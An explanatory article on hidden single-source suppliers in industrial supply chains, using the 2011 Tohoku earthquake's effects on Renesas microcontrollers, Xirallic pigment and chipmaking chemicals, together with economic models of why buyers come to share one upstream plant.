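# Hidden single-source hubs in industrial supply chains

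## What is a hidden single-source hub?

A hidden single-source hub is a supplier deep in an industrial supply chain that many manufacturers depend on, most without knowing it. They buy from it indirectly, through separate chains of suppliers that lead back to the same plant. If that plant stops, competing manufacturers with no direct supplier in common can run short of the same item at the same time. MIT News describes a 2012 disruption at one European plant that caused a shortage of a polymer most car industry suppliers used in fuel tanks, brake components and seat fabrics. Production took six months to restart.

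Much of the research on hidden single-source hubs comes from operations management and takes its examples from carmaking, where supply chains are long and inventories are small.

### Tiers, parts lists and sources

A supplier's tier is its distance from the final assembler. A tier 1 supplier sells to the assembler directly, a tier 2 supplier sells to tier 1, and so on back to raw materials. Tiers with higher numbers are called lower, or deeper. There are up to ten tiers between Ford and its raw materials, according to *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain* (Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015). A plant can be in more than one tier, since it can be two steps from a carmaker by one route and four by another.

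A bill of materials lists everything that goes into a product, and each firm keeps one for what it makes itself. A carmaker's list may have a single line for an engine control unit, the electronic box that governs fuel injection. The maker of that box lists its parts, including a circuit board, connectors and a microcontroller, a small programmable chip that controls one function of a machine. To learn which factory made the microcontroller, the carmaker would need its supplier's list as well as its own.

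A single source is the only supplier a buyer uses for an item, though others may exist, while a sole source is the only supplier that exists. A buyer can replace a single source, given time and money, but can't replace a sole source until another firm learns to make the item.

Qualification blurs this distinction in practice. It covers the tests and approvals that a part, site or production line must pass before a buyer will use it, and for some parts it is slow. Matsuo (2015), in *Implications of the Tohoku earthquake for Toyota's coordination mechanism*, reproduces the requirements that a manager at Denso, a large Japanese maker of car electronics, presented in 2010. Chips for cars were allowed a field failure rate of about one in a million, compared with about 200 in a million for consumer chips. Denso wanted samples three years ahead of supply, while a consumer-goods maker wanted them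 one year ahead. Buyers of automotive microcontrollers also usually certify the specific production line, so the chipmaker cannot easily change its equipment or recipe afterwards. A microcontroller from another company needs its own software and new tuning, because two chips with the same program can respond at different speeds. So even if a rival chipmaker has idle machines, the buyer may be unable to use its chips for a long time.

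### An invented example

Some supply chains are shaped like a diamond, rather than the pyramid people often picture, in which each tier below the assembler has more suppliers than the last. Diamond-shaped chains widen at first and then narrow to one supplier in a lower tier. *Modelling viable supply networks with cooperative adaptive financing* (2026) gives the textbook form, with a single first-tier member, many second-tier members and a single third-tier member. The same shape appears when the assembler itself is the top point.

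Suppose a carmaker buys its engine control units from three suppliers and splits its orders 44/30/26 among them. A common measure of concentration is the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares. It equals 1 when one supplier has everything and approaches 0 when a great many suppliers have a little each. Here it is

0.44² + 0.30² + 0.26² ≈ 0.35,

which is about what the carmaker would get from 2.8 suppliers of equal size. The purchasing department has reason to be content with this.

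Now suppose that all three suppliers build their units around a microcontroller from one plant. That plant has a 100 percent share at the microcontroller level, so the index there is 1. The index calculated from the carmaker's own purchasing records would still be 0.35.

If three suppliers each have an independent 2 percent chance of failing in a given year, the probability that all three fail in the same year is 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02, or 8 in a million (one year in 125,000). If they share a plant that has a 2 percent chance of failing each year, the probability of losing all three is at least 2 percent, or one year in 50. The shared plant makes total loss at least 2,500 times as likely.

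A shared plant does not necessarily raise the average loss. If the whole 2 percent risk sits in that plant, each supplier still fails in 2 percent of years, but all three fail together. When the suppliers are independent, at least one of the three fails in about 5.9 percent of years, nearly always alone, and the other two can work overtime. When the shared plant fails, no supplier can make up the shortfall. Splitting orders therefore protects a buyer against problems at its direct suppliers but not against problems further upstream.

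The factor of 2,500 assumes that the suppliers fail independently. Real suppliers are often in the same region and share its earthquakes, floods and power grid, so three of them would fail together more often than 8 times in a million years even without a common plant. The example's supply structure is realistic, though. Matsuo found that both Toyota and Honda had several direct suppliers whose microcontrollers came from a single plant owned by the Japanese chipmaker Renesas.

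### How long production stops

How much damage a failure does depends on two durations, and Simchi-Levi and colleagues define both. The time to recover is how long a supplier needs to return to full function after a disruption. The time to survive is the longest period for which the buyer's whole system can run without loss while that supplier is out. In the simplest case the rule for a stoppage is

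lost time = time to recover − time to survive, if that is positive, and otherwise zero.

With 20 weeks to recover and 6 weeks of stock, the carmaker loses 14 weeks of production.

The rule is a special case of the optimisation model that Simchi-Levi and colleagues built for Ford. In that model, lost sales of a product must be at least the demand during the recovery period, minus the stock and whatever the surviving plants can still make. For example, a carmaker that builds 5,000 cars a week, each with one microcontroller, needs 100,000 microcontrollers over a 20-week recovery. If it has 30,000 in its supply chain and no other plant can make them, it loses 70,000 cars, or 14 weeks of production. If other plants can supply part of the need, the model finds the best way to share out stock and capacity, and the loss is smaller.

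The time to recover and the time to survive are both harder to estimate than they look. Recovery continues after the machines restart, until the plant ships parts again. Matsuo gives about two months between the start of mass production and the first shipments of automotive microcontrollers, so a plant that restarts after 12 weeks has a time to recover of roughly 20 weeks. Suppliers may also be optimistic about their own recovery, as Simchi-Levi and colleagues warn. They suggest starting with the time to survive, which the buyer can work out from its own stocks and alternatives. If that time is far longer than the supplier's estimate of recovery, an error in the estimate does little harm. If it is short, the buyer should question the supplier closely. A car needs every one of its parts, so half a year's stock of seats does not help a carmaker that has only six weeks of microcontrollers.

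The method has had at least one public trial. Purdue University's *Predicting the Path to Supply-Chain Recovery* (2026) recounts that in February 2020 Simchi-Levi and a colleague used these concepts to predict that COVID-19's effect on global supply chains would peak in mid-March, when factories in the United States and Europe would run out of stock. The press reported widespread slowdowns and closures in the week of 16 March. However, Purdue now employs Simchi-Levi, and many factories closed that week because of infections and lockdowns, which makes the match weaker evidence for the method.

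### Why purchase value is a poor guide

What a buyer pays for a part has little to do with what it loses when the part is missing, but purchasing departments tend to watch the suppliers they pay the most. Suppose the microcontroller in the example costs $5, and the carmaker builds 250,000 cars a year and earns $2,000 on each. The chips cost it $1.25 million a year. The 14 lost weeks cost it $140 million in profit, more than a hundred times as much.

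At Ford, Simchi-Levi and colleagues found no correlation between the company's spending at a supplier site and the profit it would lose if the site failed. One exposure they uncovered was a low-cost sensor that the purchasing group had given little attention. SupplyChainBrain, a trade publication, cites Simchi-Levi's examples of valves that cost a few dollars and O-rings that cost a few cents. Companies often have ample stock and alternative suppliers for expensive parts but neither for these.

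Peter Kraljic's purchasing portfolio, a grid that sorts purchases by supply risk and effect on profit, classes cheap parts with risky supply as "bottleneck" items. According to *Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025), the move from many suppliers towards sole sourcing pushed more purchases into the bottleneck and critical parts of the grid. But the grid covers only what a firm buys directly. The carmaker in the example buys control units, not microcontrollers, so the plant its production depends on does not appear in its accounts.

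### The nexus supplier

In *A Theory of the Nexus Supplier*, Yan, Choi and colleagues (2015) proposed that a supplier can be critical because of its position in the supply network and the ties that come with that position. Such a nexus supplier can sit anywhere in the network. Earlier research looked instead for strategic suppliers, which matter because of their large effect on a buyer's profit and risk. It considered them one at a time and found them mostly in the top tier.

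*Business analytics* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2016) describes the theory's three types of nexus supplier. Operational nexus suppliers have many ties to others in the network and so play a large part in the end product. Informational ones have diverse connections and pick up news early. Choi first met the problem at the electronics maker LG, whose head of procurement happened to visit a tier 2 semiconductor supplier during the Great Recession and saw it raising production for several industries. LG took this as a sign of recovery and locked in low prices with its suppliers. In the monopolistic type, many supply lines lead back to the same supplier, and everyone above it depends on it for supply. A hidden hub is a monopolistic nexus supplier that most of its dependants have not noticed.

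Yan and colleagues built their typology on examples and did not test it against data. Shao, Shi and colleagues, in *A data-analytics approach to identifying hidden critical suppliers in supply networks*, turned it into a score between 0 and 1 that combines several measures of a supplier's position, including betweenness, which is how often a firm lies on the shortest path between other firms. The score ranks whole companies, so it cannot identify the critical factory or part. This matters because a large chipmaker may have one irreplaceable plant and many ordinary ones.

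*Agent-Based Disruption Simulation on an Edge-Level Product-Annotated Supply Network* (2026) gives the theory mixed support. It simulates failures in a car supply network that records which product passes along each link. Among the standard measures of position, a supplier's number of direct customers best predicted the damage its failure would do. Betweenness did not improve the prediction, because a failure hits all of a supplier's customers at once and does not travel along shortest paths. Reach further downstream also mattered, since a supplier whose customers are themselves hubs sets off larger cascades. But a ranking by reach missed 18 of the 50 most damaging suppliers, and following the chains beyond three tiers did not close the gap. Differences in how hard products were to replace explained much of what remained.

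This result comes from a model and depends on the rules its simulated firms use to find substitutes, but it fits the stoppage rule well. A supplier's position determines how many products stop without it, and the difficulty of replacing it determines how long they stop. A hub must be both hard to replace and in a position where many products depend on it, so a plant with a thousand customers is not a hub if any of forty others could take its orders the next week.

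### Who knew

After a disruption, people readily describe any shared dependence as hidden. Three situations deserve separate treatment, because the remedies differ.

Some hubs go unrecognized because no firm has combined what the plant's operator knows about its customers with what each customer knows about its suppliers. WardsAuto's *Japanese Automakers Facing New Challenges in Decade Since Earthquake* reports that in 2011 neither Toyota nor Honda could name many of the tier 4 and 5 firms that made the chemicals and resins for their cars. Matsuo adds that many of the firms damaged in the earthquake were small, little-known specialists with advanced know-how and a high market share. Only mapping the network can reveal such a hub before it fails.

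Other hubs are known to some firms in the chain but not to the final buyers. The maker of a control unit must know whose microcontroller it uses, but it may not know that its competitors use the same one, and it has little reason to tell the carmaker who supplies it. In these cases the information already exists, and the buyer's problem is to obtain it.

Renesas is the usual example, though whether it was hidden is disputed. Matsuo thinks it reasonable to assume that Denso recognised the risk of depending on the company, and finds it difficult to imagine that nobody at Toyota did. His opinion carries weight because he had advised Renesas's predecessor companies for ten years, but it is an inference, and he cites no document that would settle the question. Saying that "Toyota knew" is also imprecise, because in a large company an engineer can know which chip is in one control unit while nobody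 in purchasing has compared it with the chips in the others.

Everyone knows about the remaining hubs and tolerates them, so strictly speaking they are not hidden. In 1997 a fire destroyed much of a plant owned by Aisin Seiki, a tier 1 supplier that made 80 to 90 percent of several brake parts for Toyota. Toyota stopped 22 of its 30 assembly lines for three days. Other suppliers quickly took over the work, and within six days Toyota was back to normal operations at a somewhat reduced volume. Knowing the risk, Toyota then decided to stay with the single supplier because it judged a second one too expensive. That choice was defensible for a part that other firms could begin making within days, but it is far more dangerous for a part that takes 20 weeks to replace.

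## What did the 2011 Tohoku earthquake reveal?

The Tohoku earthquake of 11 March 2011 reduced Toyota's output for more than three months, although it left most of the company's assembly plants unharmed. By comparison, the fire at Aisin Seiki stopped most of Toyota's assembly lines for three days. The magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off Japan's north-eastern coast and caused a tsunami, which led to the meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Olcott and Oliver (2014), in *Social Capital, Sense-Making and Recovery from Disaster*, report that the three worst-hit prefectures accounted for only 2.5 percent of Japan's industrial production. But the region had a high concentration of factories making electronics, chips and car parts, and some of these factories supplied plants worldwide.

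### The search for missing parts

Most of Toyota's Japanese assembly plants are around Nagoya and on the southern island of Kyushu, far from the damage. Toyota nevertheless closed all its domestic plants from 14 to 26 March. On 28 March it restarted production of three hybrid models at two plants, and by 18 April it had 17 domestic plants running at half capacity. Another plant, in the disaster area, reopened in mid-May. Toyota had the assembly lines and the workers but lacked parts, and at first it did not know which parts were missing.

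According to Matsuo, Toyota took a week to list 500 parts, from 200 locations, that would be hard to obtain. It could trace supplies to the second tier but generally kept no record of firms below that. Olcott and Oliver report that the carmakers had known almost nothing about even their second-tier suppliers. Matsuo worked mainly from the Japanese press and from Renesas, while Olcott and Oliver interviewed managers at Renesas, Denso, Mitsubishi Electric and two Hitachi companies, so neither account rests on interviews with Toyota.

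They also differ on how long Toyota needed to compile its list. Olcott and Oliver date the estimate of 500 parts from 200 locations to the beginning of April, about three weeks after the earthquake. Since the totals are identical, both probably describe the same list, with Matsuo giving the time Toyota spent compiling it and Olcott and Oliver the date by which the estimate was in circulation. A retired Toyota production expert, whom the company recalled to help with repairs, told The Truth About Cars' *An Unsung Hero Recalls How A Worldwide Crisis Was Averted* of 659 cases of suppliers in serious trouble. This figure counts cases, not parts, so it doesn't conflict with the estimate of 500 parts.

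The list of missing parts shrank from 500 to 150 in April and 30 in May. Most of the shortages were therefore brief, but output did not recover in proportion because the parts still missing were enough to hold up assembly. *The Motor Vehicle Supply Chain*, a May 2011 Congressional Research Service report, reports that Toyota, with more than 150 parts missing, closed its North American plants on Mondays and Fridays and ran them at half speed on the other three days, which comes to 30 percent of capacity.

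Other carmakers also had to trace problems through their supply chains. Honda had lost the use of its purchasing head office, so it set up an emergency one and checked its suppliers part by part, including those in the second and third tiers. Nissan counted 40 suppliers with critical production problems in March and about half as many in early May. One firm identified in these searches was Fujikura Rubber, which had 1,333 employees and made rubber parts for some of Toyota's cars. Denso put its plans for an air-conditioner factory on hold and lent the building to Fujikura.

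### How far output fell

The table shows the change in the number of cars built in Japan each month compared with the same month of 2010. Matsuo compiled the monthly output from Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association figures.

| 2011 | Toyota | Honda | Nissan | All Japanese carmakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | −62.7% | −62.9% | −52.4% | −57.3% |
| April | −78.4% | −81.0% | −48.7% | −60.1% |
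| May | −54.4% | −53.4% | +0.8% | −30.9% |
| June | −15.9% | −50.6% | +1.9% | −13.9% |
| July | −12.5% | −18.5% | +15.3% | −8.9% |
| August | +11.9% | −17.2% | −2.5% | +1.8% |

Olcott and Oliver give the same three March figures for Toyota, Honda and Nissan but write that output fell *to* those percentages of the previous month's level, not *by* them. Toyota's working days support Matsuo's version. The company had worked nine of the month's 23 weekdays, or 39 percent, when it shut its plants, which is consistent with a fall of about 63 percent.

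Recovery was faster than almost anyone had forecast. On 22 April Toyota expected normal production only in November or December, but on 11 May it brought the date forward to June. In the BBC's *How Japan's car industry almost shut down*, the industry analyst Koji Endo expected Japanese carmakers to run below half capacity until the end of the year. By August their combined output in Japan was above its level a year earlier.

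Nissan recovered in two months, Toyota in three and Honda in four. Matsuo suggests that the difference may come from the shape of the supply chains, since Toyota and Honda both depended on the same Renesas plant through several suppliers. This is plausible but unproven, because Nissan was a Renesas customer too. *The global supply chain* (Powell, 2011) cites analysts who credited Nissan's ability to raise production at plants elsewhere. Its engine factory in Tennessee, which normally supplied only cars for the American market, began shipping engines to Asia. That helped replace the output of Nissan's damaged engine plant at Iwaki, which reopened on 17 May. Both explanations could be right, and three companies are too few to show how much each contributed.

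### The Renesas plant at Naka

Toyota had reduced its reliance on Denso, whose share of its electronic control systems, such as those for fuel injection, fell from 74.0 percent in 1992 to 43.6 percent in 2007. The earthquake revealed that all of Toyota's first-tier suppliers of these systems bought the same microcontrollers from a single Renesas factory at Naka, north of Tokyo. Honda's three suppliers, Denso, Keihin and Hitachi Automotive Systems, bought theirs there as well. Shifting business away from Denso had therefore given Toyota no protection against the loss of Naka. Strict quality requirements and software written for one particular chip had tied the control-unit makers to the plant.

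Published estimates of the Naka plant's share of the world market for automotive microcontrollers range from 20 to 40 percent. Matsuo, using data from the market research firm iSuppli, gives the plant 20 percent in 2010 and its owner, Renesas, 44 percent. The Congressional Research Service gives the plant as much as 40 percent, while The Truth About Cars gives the whole company 20 percent. Both seem to have confused the plant with the company. WardsAuto also puts the company's share above 40 percent, so Matsuo's figures are the better choice.

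Renesas's Naka plant made a fifth of the world's automotive microcontrollers but all of those in some of Toyota's and Honda's control units, so its global share was a poor guide to what a particular buyer stood to lose. Renesas could not easily move the work to another of its plants, because the company had formed only a year earlier from the chip businesses of Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric and NEC, whose factories had developed different processes. A chip designed for a former Hitachi plant was hard to make in a former NEC plant, even on wafers of the same size.

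The earthquake first stopped eight of Renesas's 22 Japanese factories. Two weeks later, Renesas reported that Naka was the only one still shut because of earthquake damage. Parts of the walls and ceilings had fallen in its clean rooms, the dust-free halls where chips are made, and people could walk into them in street shoes. The earthquake had damaged or destroyed hundreds of precision machines. The Toyota expert recalled 1,700 machines and other equipment that needed repair and realignment, acid leaking from pipes, and aftershocks every two hours. The site had no electricity, and the first outside helpers arrived only 17 days after the earthquake.

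At the peak, more than 2,500 people a day came from carmakers, electronics firms, equipment makers and builders to help Renesas, and work went on around the clock. Renesas told Olcott and Oliver that between 200 and 400 companies took part and contributed about 80,000 working days. The companies started work without contracts and agreed to settle the costs afterwards.

Renesas ran the repair on two levels. An "Upper Group" of representatives from the helping companies worked in one large room, with each team's task and progress posted on the walls. They decided what was needed next and called in electricians or machine specialists from their own firms. A "Lower Group" did the repairs, and its members changed with the phase of the work. Most of them had never seen a chip factory, so Renesas engineers began by teaching them what a particle was and why a clean room mattered. Many jobs ran in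 parallel. For example, while some teams repaired the building, others disconnected 150 chemical pumps and sent them to their makers, who rebuilt and returned them within ten days.

Renesas restarted mass production on 1 June, less than three months after the earthquake. Matsuo says this halved the expected time, since Renesas had forecast on 21 March that it would restart on 1 September. The Toyota expert, who arrived at the beginning of April, also remembers hearing September. But Renesas (2011) publicly announced on 28 March that it aimed to restart part of its production in July, and later moved the date to 15 June and then to 1 June. Compared with the July target, the helpers saved about one month. The September date may have been a more cautious private estimate, or it may have referred to fuller production. Either way, the saving is measured against a forecast Renesas made while its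 clean rooms were still in ruins.

The shortage continued after the restart because of the usual two-month lag before shipment. Naka shipped its first new microcontrollers at the beginning of August, 20 weeks after the earthquake. In June, other Renesas factories and outside foundries, which make chips designed by others, were supplying about 10 percent of Naka's former capacity. That month, Renesas expected its shipments, including those from these other plants, to return to their earlier level by the end of September.

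These dates do not fit well with the common account in which the loss of Naka alone crippled the carmakers. Toyota's output was lowest in April, when the supply chain should still have held microcontrollers. By July it was only 12.5 percent below the previous year, although Naka had not yet shipped anything new. Stocks and chips from other plants must have filled much of the gap, and the 150 parts missing in April must explain a good share of that month's loss. Endo's claim that the lost output of early 2011 was mostly due to Renesas is probably too strong. Still, Toyota's executive vice president at the time, Takeshi Uchiyamada, later told WardsAuto that "electronics was our biggest problem". The repair at Naka probably helped most later in the year. With a September restart, the first new chips would have reached customers in November, long after ordinary stocks had run out.

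Freescale, an American company, was the second-largest maker of automotive microcontrollers, with 22 percent of the market. The earthquake damaged its plant near Sendai so badly that the company never reopened it. But Freescale had already planned to close the plant in December 2011, so it had built up stocks, which it used to supply customers.

After the earthquake, Renesas urged customers to hold enough chips for 3.5 to 4.5 months. If they had held that much in March 2011, they could have covered all but the last few weeks before the Naka factory resumed shipments. Renesas also aimed to restart within one month after another earthquake of the same strength, and planned to reinforce its buildings and equipment. It arranged for other factories to make Naka's products. GlobalFoundries, a contract chipmaker, got part of the automotive work because it had taken over an old Hitachi plant that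 some Renesas engineers knew. Renesas expected these second sources to supply half of Naka's former capacity by October 2011.

It was unclear how much of this the company could afford. It sold 100,000 different products, compared with about 40,000 at foreign rivals of similar size, and a second production line is profitable only for a chip that sells in large numbers. It had also lost more than $1.3 billion in each of the three financial years to March 2011. In December 2012 it announced a rescue worth 150 billion yen, led by a state-backed fund, in which Toyota, Nissan and Denso took small shareholdings. By then, Toyota had built a database of its lower-tier suppliers.

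### Xirallic

The chip shortage affected functions that a car cannot do without, but the earthquake also caused a shortage of Xirallic, a pigment of coated aluminium oxide flakes that makes metallic paint glitter. The German company Merck KGaA made it at Onahama, about 57 km south of the Fukushima Daiichi power station. Onahama was the only plant in the world that made the pigment, according to CHEManager's *Automakers Face Paint Shortage After Japan Quake* (2011), WardsAuto and the Congressional Research Service. C&I's *In the aftermath of the Japanese quake* (2011) describes it more narrowly as the only such plant in Japan.

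Merck obviously knew this before the earthquake. The carmakers were at least one step removed, because they buy paint from companies that buy the pigment. At least one carmaker, Ford, had no ready replacement, since it was still looking into other materials at the end of March. Merck had added to the risk by keeping its significant stocks in the same factory, as *Pigment maker's lesson from Japan quake* (2013) recounts.

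The plant suffered some damage, but C&I attributes its closure mainly to the loss of electricity and other utilities and the nearby nuclear accident. Merck also cited damage to some employees' homes, according to Just Auto. Repairs began on 4 April and production resumed on 8 May, a little over eight weeks after the earthquake. Merck expected regular output in June.

Chrysler restricted orders in ten colours, including two blacks, three reds, Bronze Star, Hunter Green and Billet Silver. Ford stopped taking orders for several pickups and large sport utility vehicles in "tuxedo black" and cut back on three reds. It expected to resume these colours in June or July with a replacement source. Honda and Hyundai said they would use other pigments. Volkswagen, BMW and General Motors were also customers.

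It is unclear whether Toyota restricted orders. Its spokesman told CHEManager in March that the company used Xirallic but had not restricted orders as far as he knew, whereas Just Auto reported in April that Ford, Toyota and General Motors had all stopped orders in certain colours. Toyota may have changed its policy between the two reports, or Just Auto may have mistaken a list of Xirallic users for a list of companies restricting orders.

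Whichever is right, the shortage of Xirallic pigment did far less harm than the shortage of microcontrollers. Chrysler expected no effect on production, and buyers who could not get tuxedo black could choose another colour. The Congressional Research Service cites a report that carmakers and dealers lost the extra margin they earned on the glittering paints. Most cars could do without Xirallic, which otherwise met every condition for a hidden hub, so the shortage became famous largely because it was easy to explain to the public.

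Merck then set up a second production line in Germany, at Gernsheim according to the 2013 article and at its Darmstadt headquarters according to WardsAuto. It also spread its stocks over three warehouses, in Japan, Germany and the American state of Georgia. When Merck launched a new pigment called Meoxal in 2012, it again used only the Onahama plant, because early sales were too small to justify two plants. But this time it held several months' supply in the three warehouses, which lengthened its customers' time to survive and costs much less than a second factory.

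### Chemicals for chipmaking

Chipmakers use very pure hydrogen peroxide to clean and etch silicon wafers. Japan's largest producer, Mitsubishi Gas Chemical, had plants at Yokkaichi and at Kashima, on the coast east of Tokyo. Industrial Info Resources reported that damage at Kashima disabled 104,000 tons of the company's annual capacity of about 155,000 tons, or two-thirds. Matsuo lists hydrogen peroxide among the chipmaking chemicals that ran short.

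This plant was not a hidden single source. Its owner was a well-known market leader, and Mitsubishi Gas Chemical was soon ordering both ordinary and high-purity peroxide from elsewhere in Asia and from North America. Surprisingly, a lack of hydrogen peroxide led Sumitomo to close a factory at Ehime, on the south-western island of Shikoku, hundreds of kilometres from the earthquake zone. The factory made caprolactam, the raw material for a type of nylon. C&I expected it to restart quickly once supplies improved.

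It is hard to establish how long the peroxide shortage lasted or what the industry changed because of it. In 2020 Mitsubishi Gas Chemical decided to make the raw chemical in Taiwan as well as purifying it there. The company's announcement, *MGC To Build Integrated Production From Raw To Super-Pure Hydrogen Peroxide* (Chemical Online, 2020), gives growing demand for semiconductors as the reason, so the decision is weak evidence that the company was responding to the 2011 shortage.

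The size of a plant was a poor predictor of the disruption its loss caused. Mitsubishi Chemical lost two ethylene plants at Kashima for nearly ten weeks. The plants had almost 10 percent of Japan's capacity for ethylene, a raw material for many plastics and rubbers. Analysts feared the shortage would become the worst bottleneck in the car industry, but WardsAuto reports that buyers found other sources.

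Mitsubishi Gas Chemical, the company that lost its peroxide plant, also dominated a much more specialised material, bismaleimide triazine (BT) resin. The company invented the resin, which goes into the thin boards on which manufacturers mount chips inside their packages. A subsidiary produced it in Fukushima prefecture, at a plant that closed on 11 March. Customers for phones and tablets were several steps away from this plant, but the electronics trade knew of its dominance. eeNews Europe's *BT resin in full production in May, says maker* describes the company as a near monopolist.

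Mitsubishi Gas Chemical first planned to restore a quarter of its output in April, concentrating on the grades used in mobile devices. It then announced that it would return to its earlier level at the beginning of May, about seven weeks after the earthquake, but warned that shortages of electricity or raw materials could disrupt this schedule. eeNews Europe expected only a minor effect on phones and tablets, partly because other components were already running late. The announcement was about restarting the existing plant, and eeNews Europe mentions no plan for a second one.

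## Why do many buyers come to depend on one factory without seeing it?

At least seven companies besides Renesas sold automotive microcontrollers in 2010, so it did not have a near monopoly like Mitsubishi Gas Chemical's in BT resin. Yet the competing firms that made control units for Toyota and Honda all bought their microcontrollers from Renesas's plant at Naka. They made the same choice because each had much the same good reasons for it.

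### How separate choices lead to one plant

Quality requirements shorten the list of possible suppliers. Denso's limit is about one failure per million chips, against about 200 for consumer chips. Matsuo estimates that a car has 50 or more microcontrollers, so at the consumer rate about one car in 100 would have a faulty one, compared with one in 20,000 at Denso's limit. A fault is also more serious in a car than in a phone, because a failure in the car's controls can kill someone. Automotive chips also had to withstand ten times the vibration of consumer chips and last 20 years instead of ten. Matsuo thinks few companies could meet these standards apart from NEC Electronics and Renesas Technology, which merged in 2010 to form today's Renesas. This may be too narrow, since Freescale had more than a fifth of the world market, but the list was certainly short. Foundries did not make automotive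 microcontrollers at all.

Small volumes make a second factory expensive. Carmakers need the same chip for ten years or more, and spares after that, so a chipmaker has to keep several generations of equipment running. Renesas made its automotive chips in an older building at Naka, while a newer one on the same site made chips for mobile phones. To make the automotive chips elsewhere, Renesas would have had to invest in another factory and change that factory's processes. The factory's other products might then have been better, and more expensive, than their buyers needed.

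Software ties the buyer to a particular chip. By about 2010, a car contained 5 to 10 million lines of embedded software, and the makers of control units wrote their share of it for the chips they had chosen. Matsuo argues that they could not afford to write a second version for another company's chip. They also had a reason to use the same chip in the next model, because they had already paid for the software.

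Certification then ties the chip to a production line. A buyer that has tested and approved one line gains little, in a normal year, from paying to test another. Each new customer also adds volume, which spreads the line's fixed costs and gives its engineers more experience, making the line more attractive to the next customer.

A merger between suppliers can undo a buyer's precautions. Hitachi and Mitsubishi Electric combined their chip divisions as Renesas Technology in 2003, and NEC Electronics joined them in April 2010. A company that had split its orders between NEC and Renesas Technology in March 2010 had a single supplier a month later. The merged company kept its separate factories, so an earthquake at Naka would still have spared the former NEC plants. The merger mainly added a financial risk, because one bankruptcy could now have cut off both sources. Closures further down the chain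 had a similar effect. Japanese carmakers had once bought mainly from separate groups of suppliers, but during the 1990s weaker firms in the lower tiers disappeared and the survivors sold to several groups at once.

None of these steps broke Toyota's own rules. Toyota avoids single sourcing in principle, partly because suppliers that compete for its orders work harder to improve. But it applied this policy to the suppliers it dealt with directly, and those suppliers chose their own chips.

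### Who would pay for a second source?

The carmaker in the earlier example would lose $140 million in profit if its microcontroller plant failed. With a 2 percent chance of failure each year, its expected loss is $2.8 million a year. If two rivals of the same size use the same chip from the same plant, the three carmakers' combined expected loss is $8.4 million a year. A second production line, qualified and ready to take over, would cost $6 million a year and prevent nearly all of this loss.

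The second line is worth more than it costs, but no carmaker will pay for it alone. A carmaker that did would spend $6 million to avoid a $2.8 million loss, while its rivals would receive the other $5.6 million of the benefit without paying.

The chipmaker has even less reason to pay. During the 14 lost weeks it would fail to sell 70,000 chips to each of the three carmakers, a total of just over $1 million at $5 a chip. With a 2 percent chance of failure, its expected loss of sales is $21,000 a year. The carmakers together need only 750,000 chips a year, so the chipmaker would have to raise its price from $5 to $13 to recover the $6 million. A control-unit maker that competes on price would then look for a cheaper chip.

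If the three carmakers shared the cost, each would pay $2 million and come out $0.8 million ahead. But they would first have to find out that they depend on the same plant, and even then the deal might fail. If the line cost only $5 million, two carmakers could profitably pay $2.5 million each, and the third would then gain most by paying nothing.

This reasoning assumes that everyone can use the second line. A carmaker that could reserve it would keep building cars while its rivals stood idle, and might win some of their customers. That could be worth far more than $2.8 million a year, so the carmaker might pay for the line. But it would also have a good reason not to tell its rivals about the shared plant.

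### What the economic models add

In the example, the chipmaker does nothing to reduce the risk because it has little to lose. Suppliers may even gain from a shared source. Ang, Iancu and Swinney (2017), in *Disruption Risk and Optimal Sourcing in Multitier Supply Networks*, studied a manufacturer that sets the contracts of its two tier 1 suppliers but can't choose their sources. Each supplier can buy a part from a cheap source that sometimes fails or from a more expensive one that never does. The supply chain is V-shaped if the suppliers use different cheap sources and diamond-shaped if they use the same one.

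A tier 1 supplier that cannot deliver loses only its own margin, so the manufacturer must pay it a great deal to be careful. Say a cheap part costs $3 and fails to arrive one time in five, while a reliable part costs $5. If the manufacturer pays a price *p* for each finished unit, the supplier earns *p* − 5 with the reliable part and an average of 0.8 × (*p* − 3) with the cheap one. The supplier earns more with the reliable part only if *p* is above $13, and most of that price is profit. In a diamond, where tier 1 suppliers share a source, splitting orders protects the manufacturer less, so it relies more on paying suppliers to be careful. The suppliers may therefore prefer to share a source.

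In the paper's *Supplemental Appendix* (2014), Ang and colleagues calculated the outcome for 8,400 combinations of costs, risks and revenues, and the manufacturer did best with the V shape in every one. But the V shape was an equilibrium, meaning that neither supplier would gain by switching, in 91 percent of cases when the manufacturer's revenue per unit was lowest and in only 15 percent when it was highest. A diamond around the safer of the two cheap sources was an equilibrium in at least 91 percent of cases at every level of revenue. These percentages come from a grid of invented parameters, not real supply chains, but the trend is worrying because the manufacturers with the most to lose were the least likely to get separate sources.

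A penalty for missing deliveries can remove the conflict. With a price of $5 and a penalty of $8 for each missing unit, the supplier in the example would make no profit from either part, so it would gain nothing from a diamond. The suppliers' extra profit also depends on the manufacturer knowing about the overlap and paying to offset it. The theory is therefore better at explaining why a buyer might be unable to get rid of a diamond than why it would fail to notice one.

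Bimpikis, Fearing and Tahbaz-Salehi, in *Multi-Sourcing and Miscoordination in Supply Chain Networks*, show that overlap can also result from ordinary caution, even if all the suppliers are identical. Suppose that each of two tier 2 plants, independently of the other, delivers its full order in 85 percent of years, half of it in 10 percent and nothing in 5 percent. A manufacturer has two tier 1 suppliers, each of which can run only if it gets at least 70 percent of its parts. If each supplier uses its own plant, each stops in 15 percent of years, and both stop together in 2.25 percent. If each splits its orders equally between the two plants, it stops in only 10.75 percent of years, but the two always stop together. Splitting orders makes each supplier safer but makes the manufacturer almost five times as likely to lose both. A manufacturer that can manage for a while with one supplier, but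 not with none, would therefore prefer that they use separate plants.

This result depends on the 70 percent threshold. Bimpikis and his co-authors prove that the conflict disappears if each additional part always adds less to a supplier's output than the one before, or always adds more. But real firms often face similar thresholds, such as a fixed cost of starting production or a level of sales below which they go bankrupt. Penalties for missed deliveries may not help in such cases, because a supplier can reduce its expected penalties by splitting its orders.

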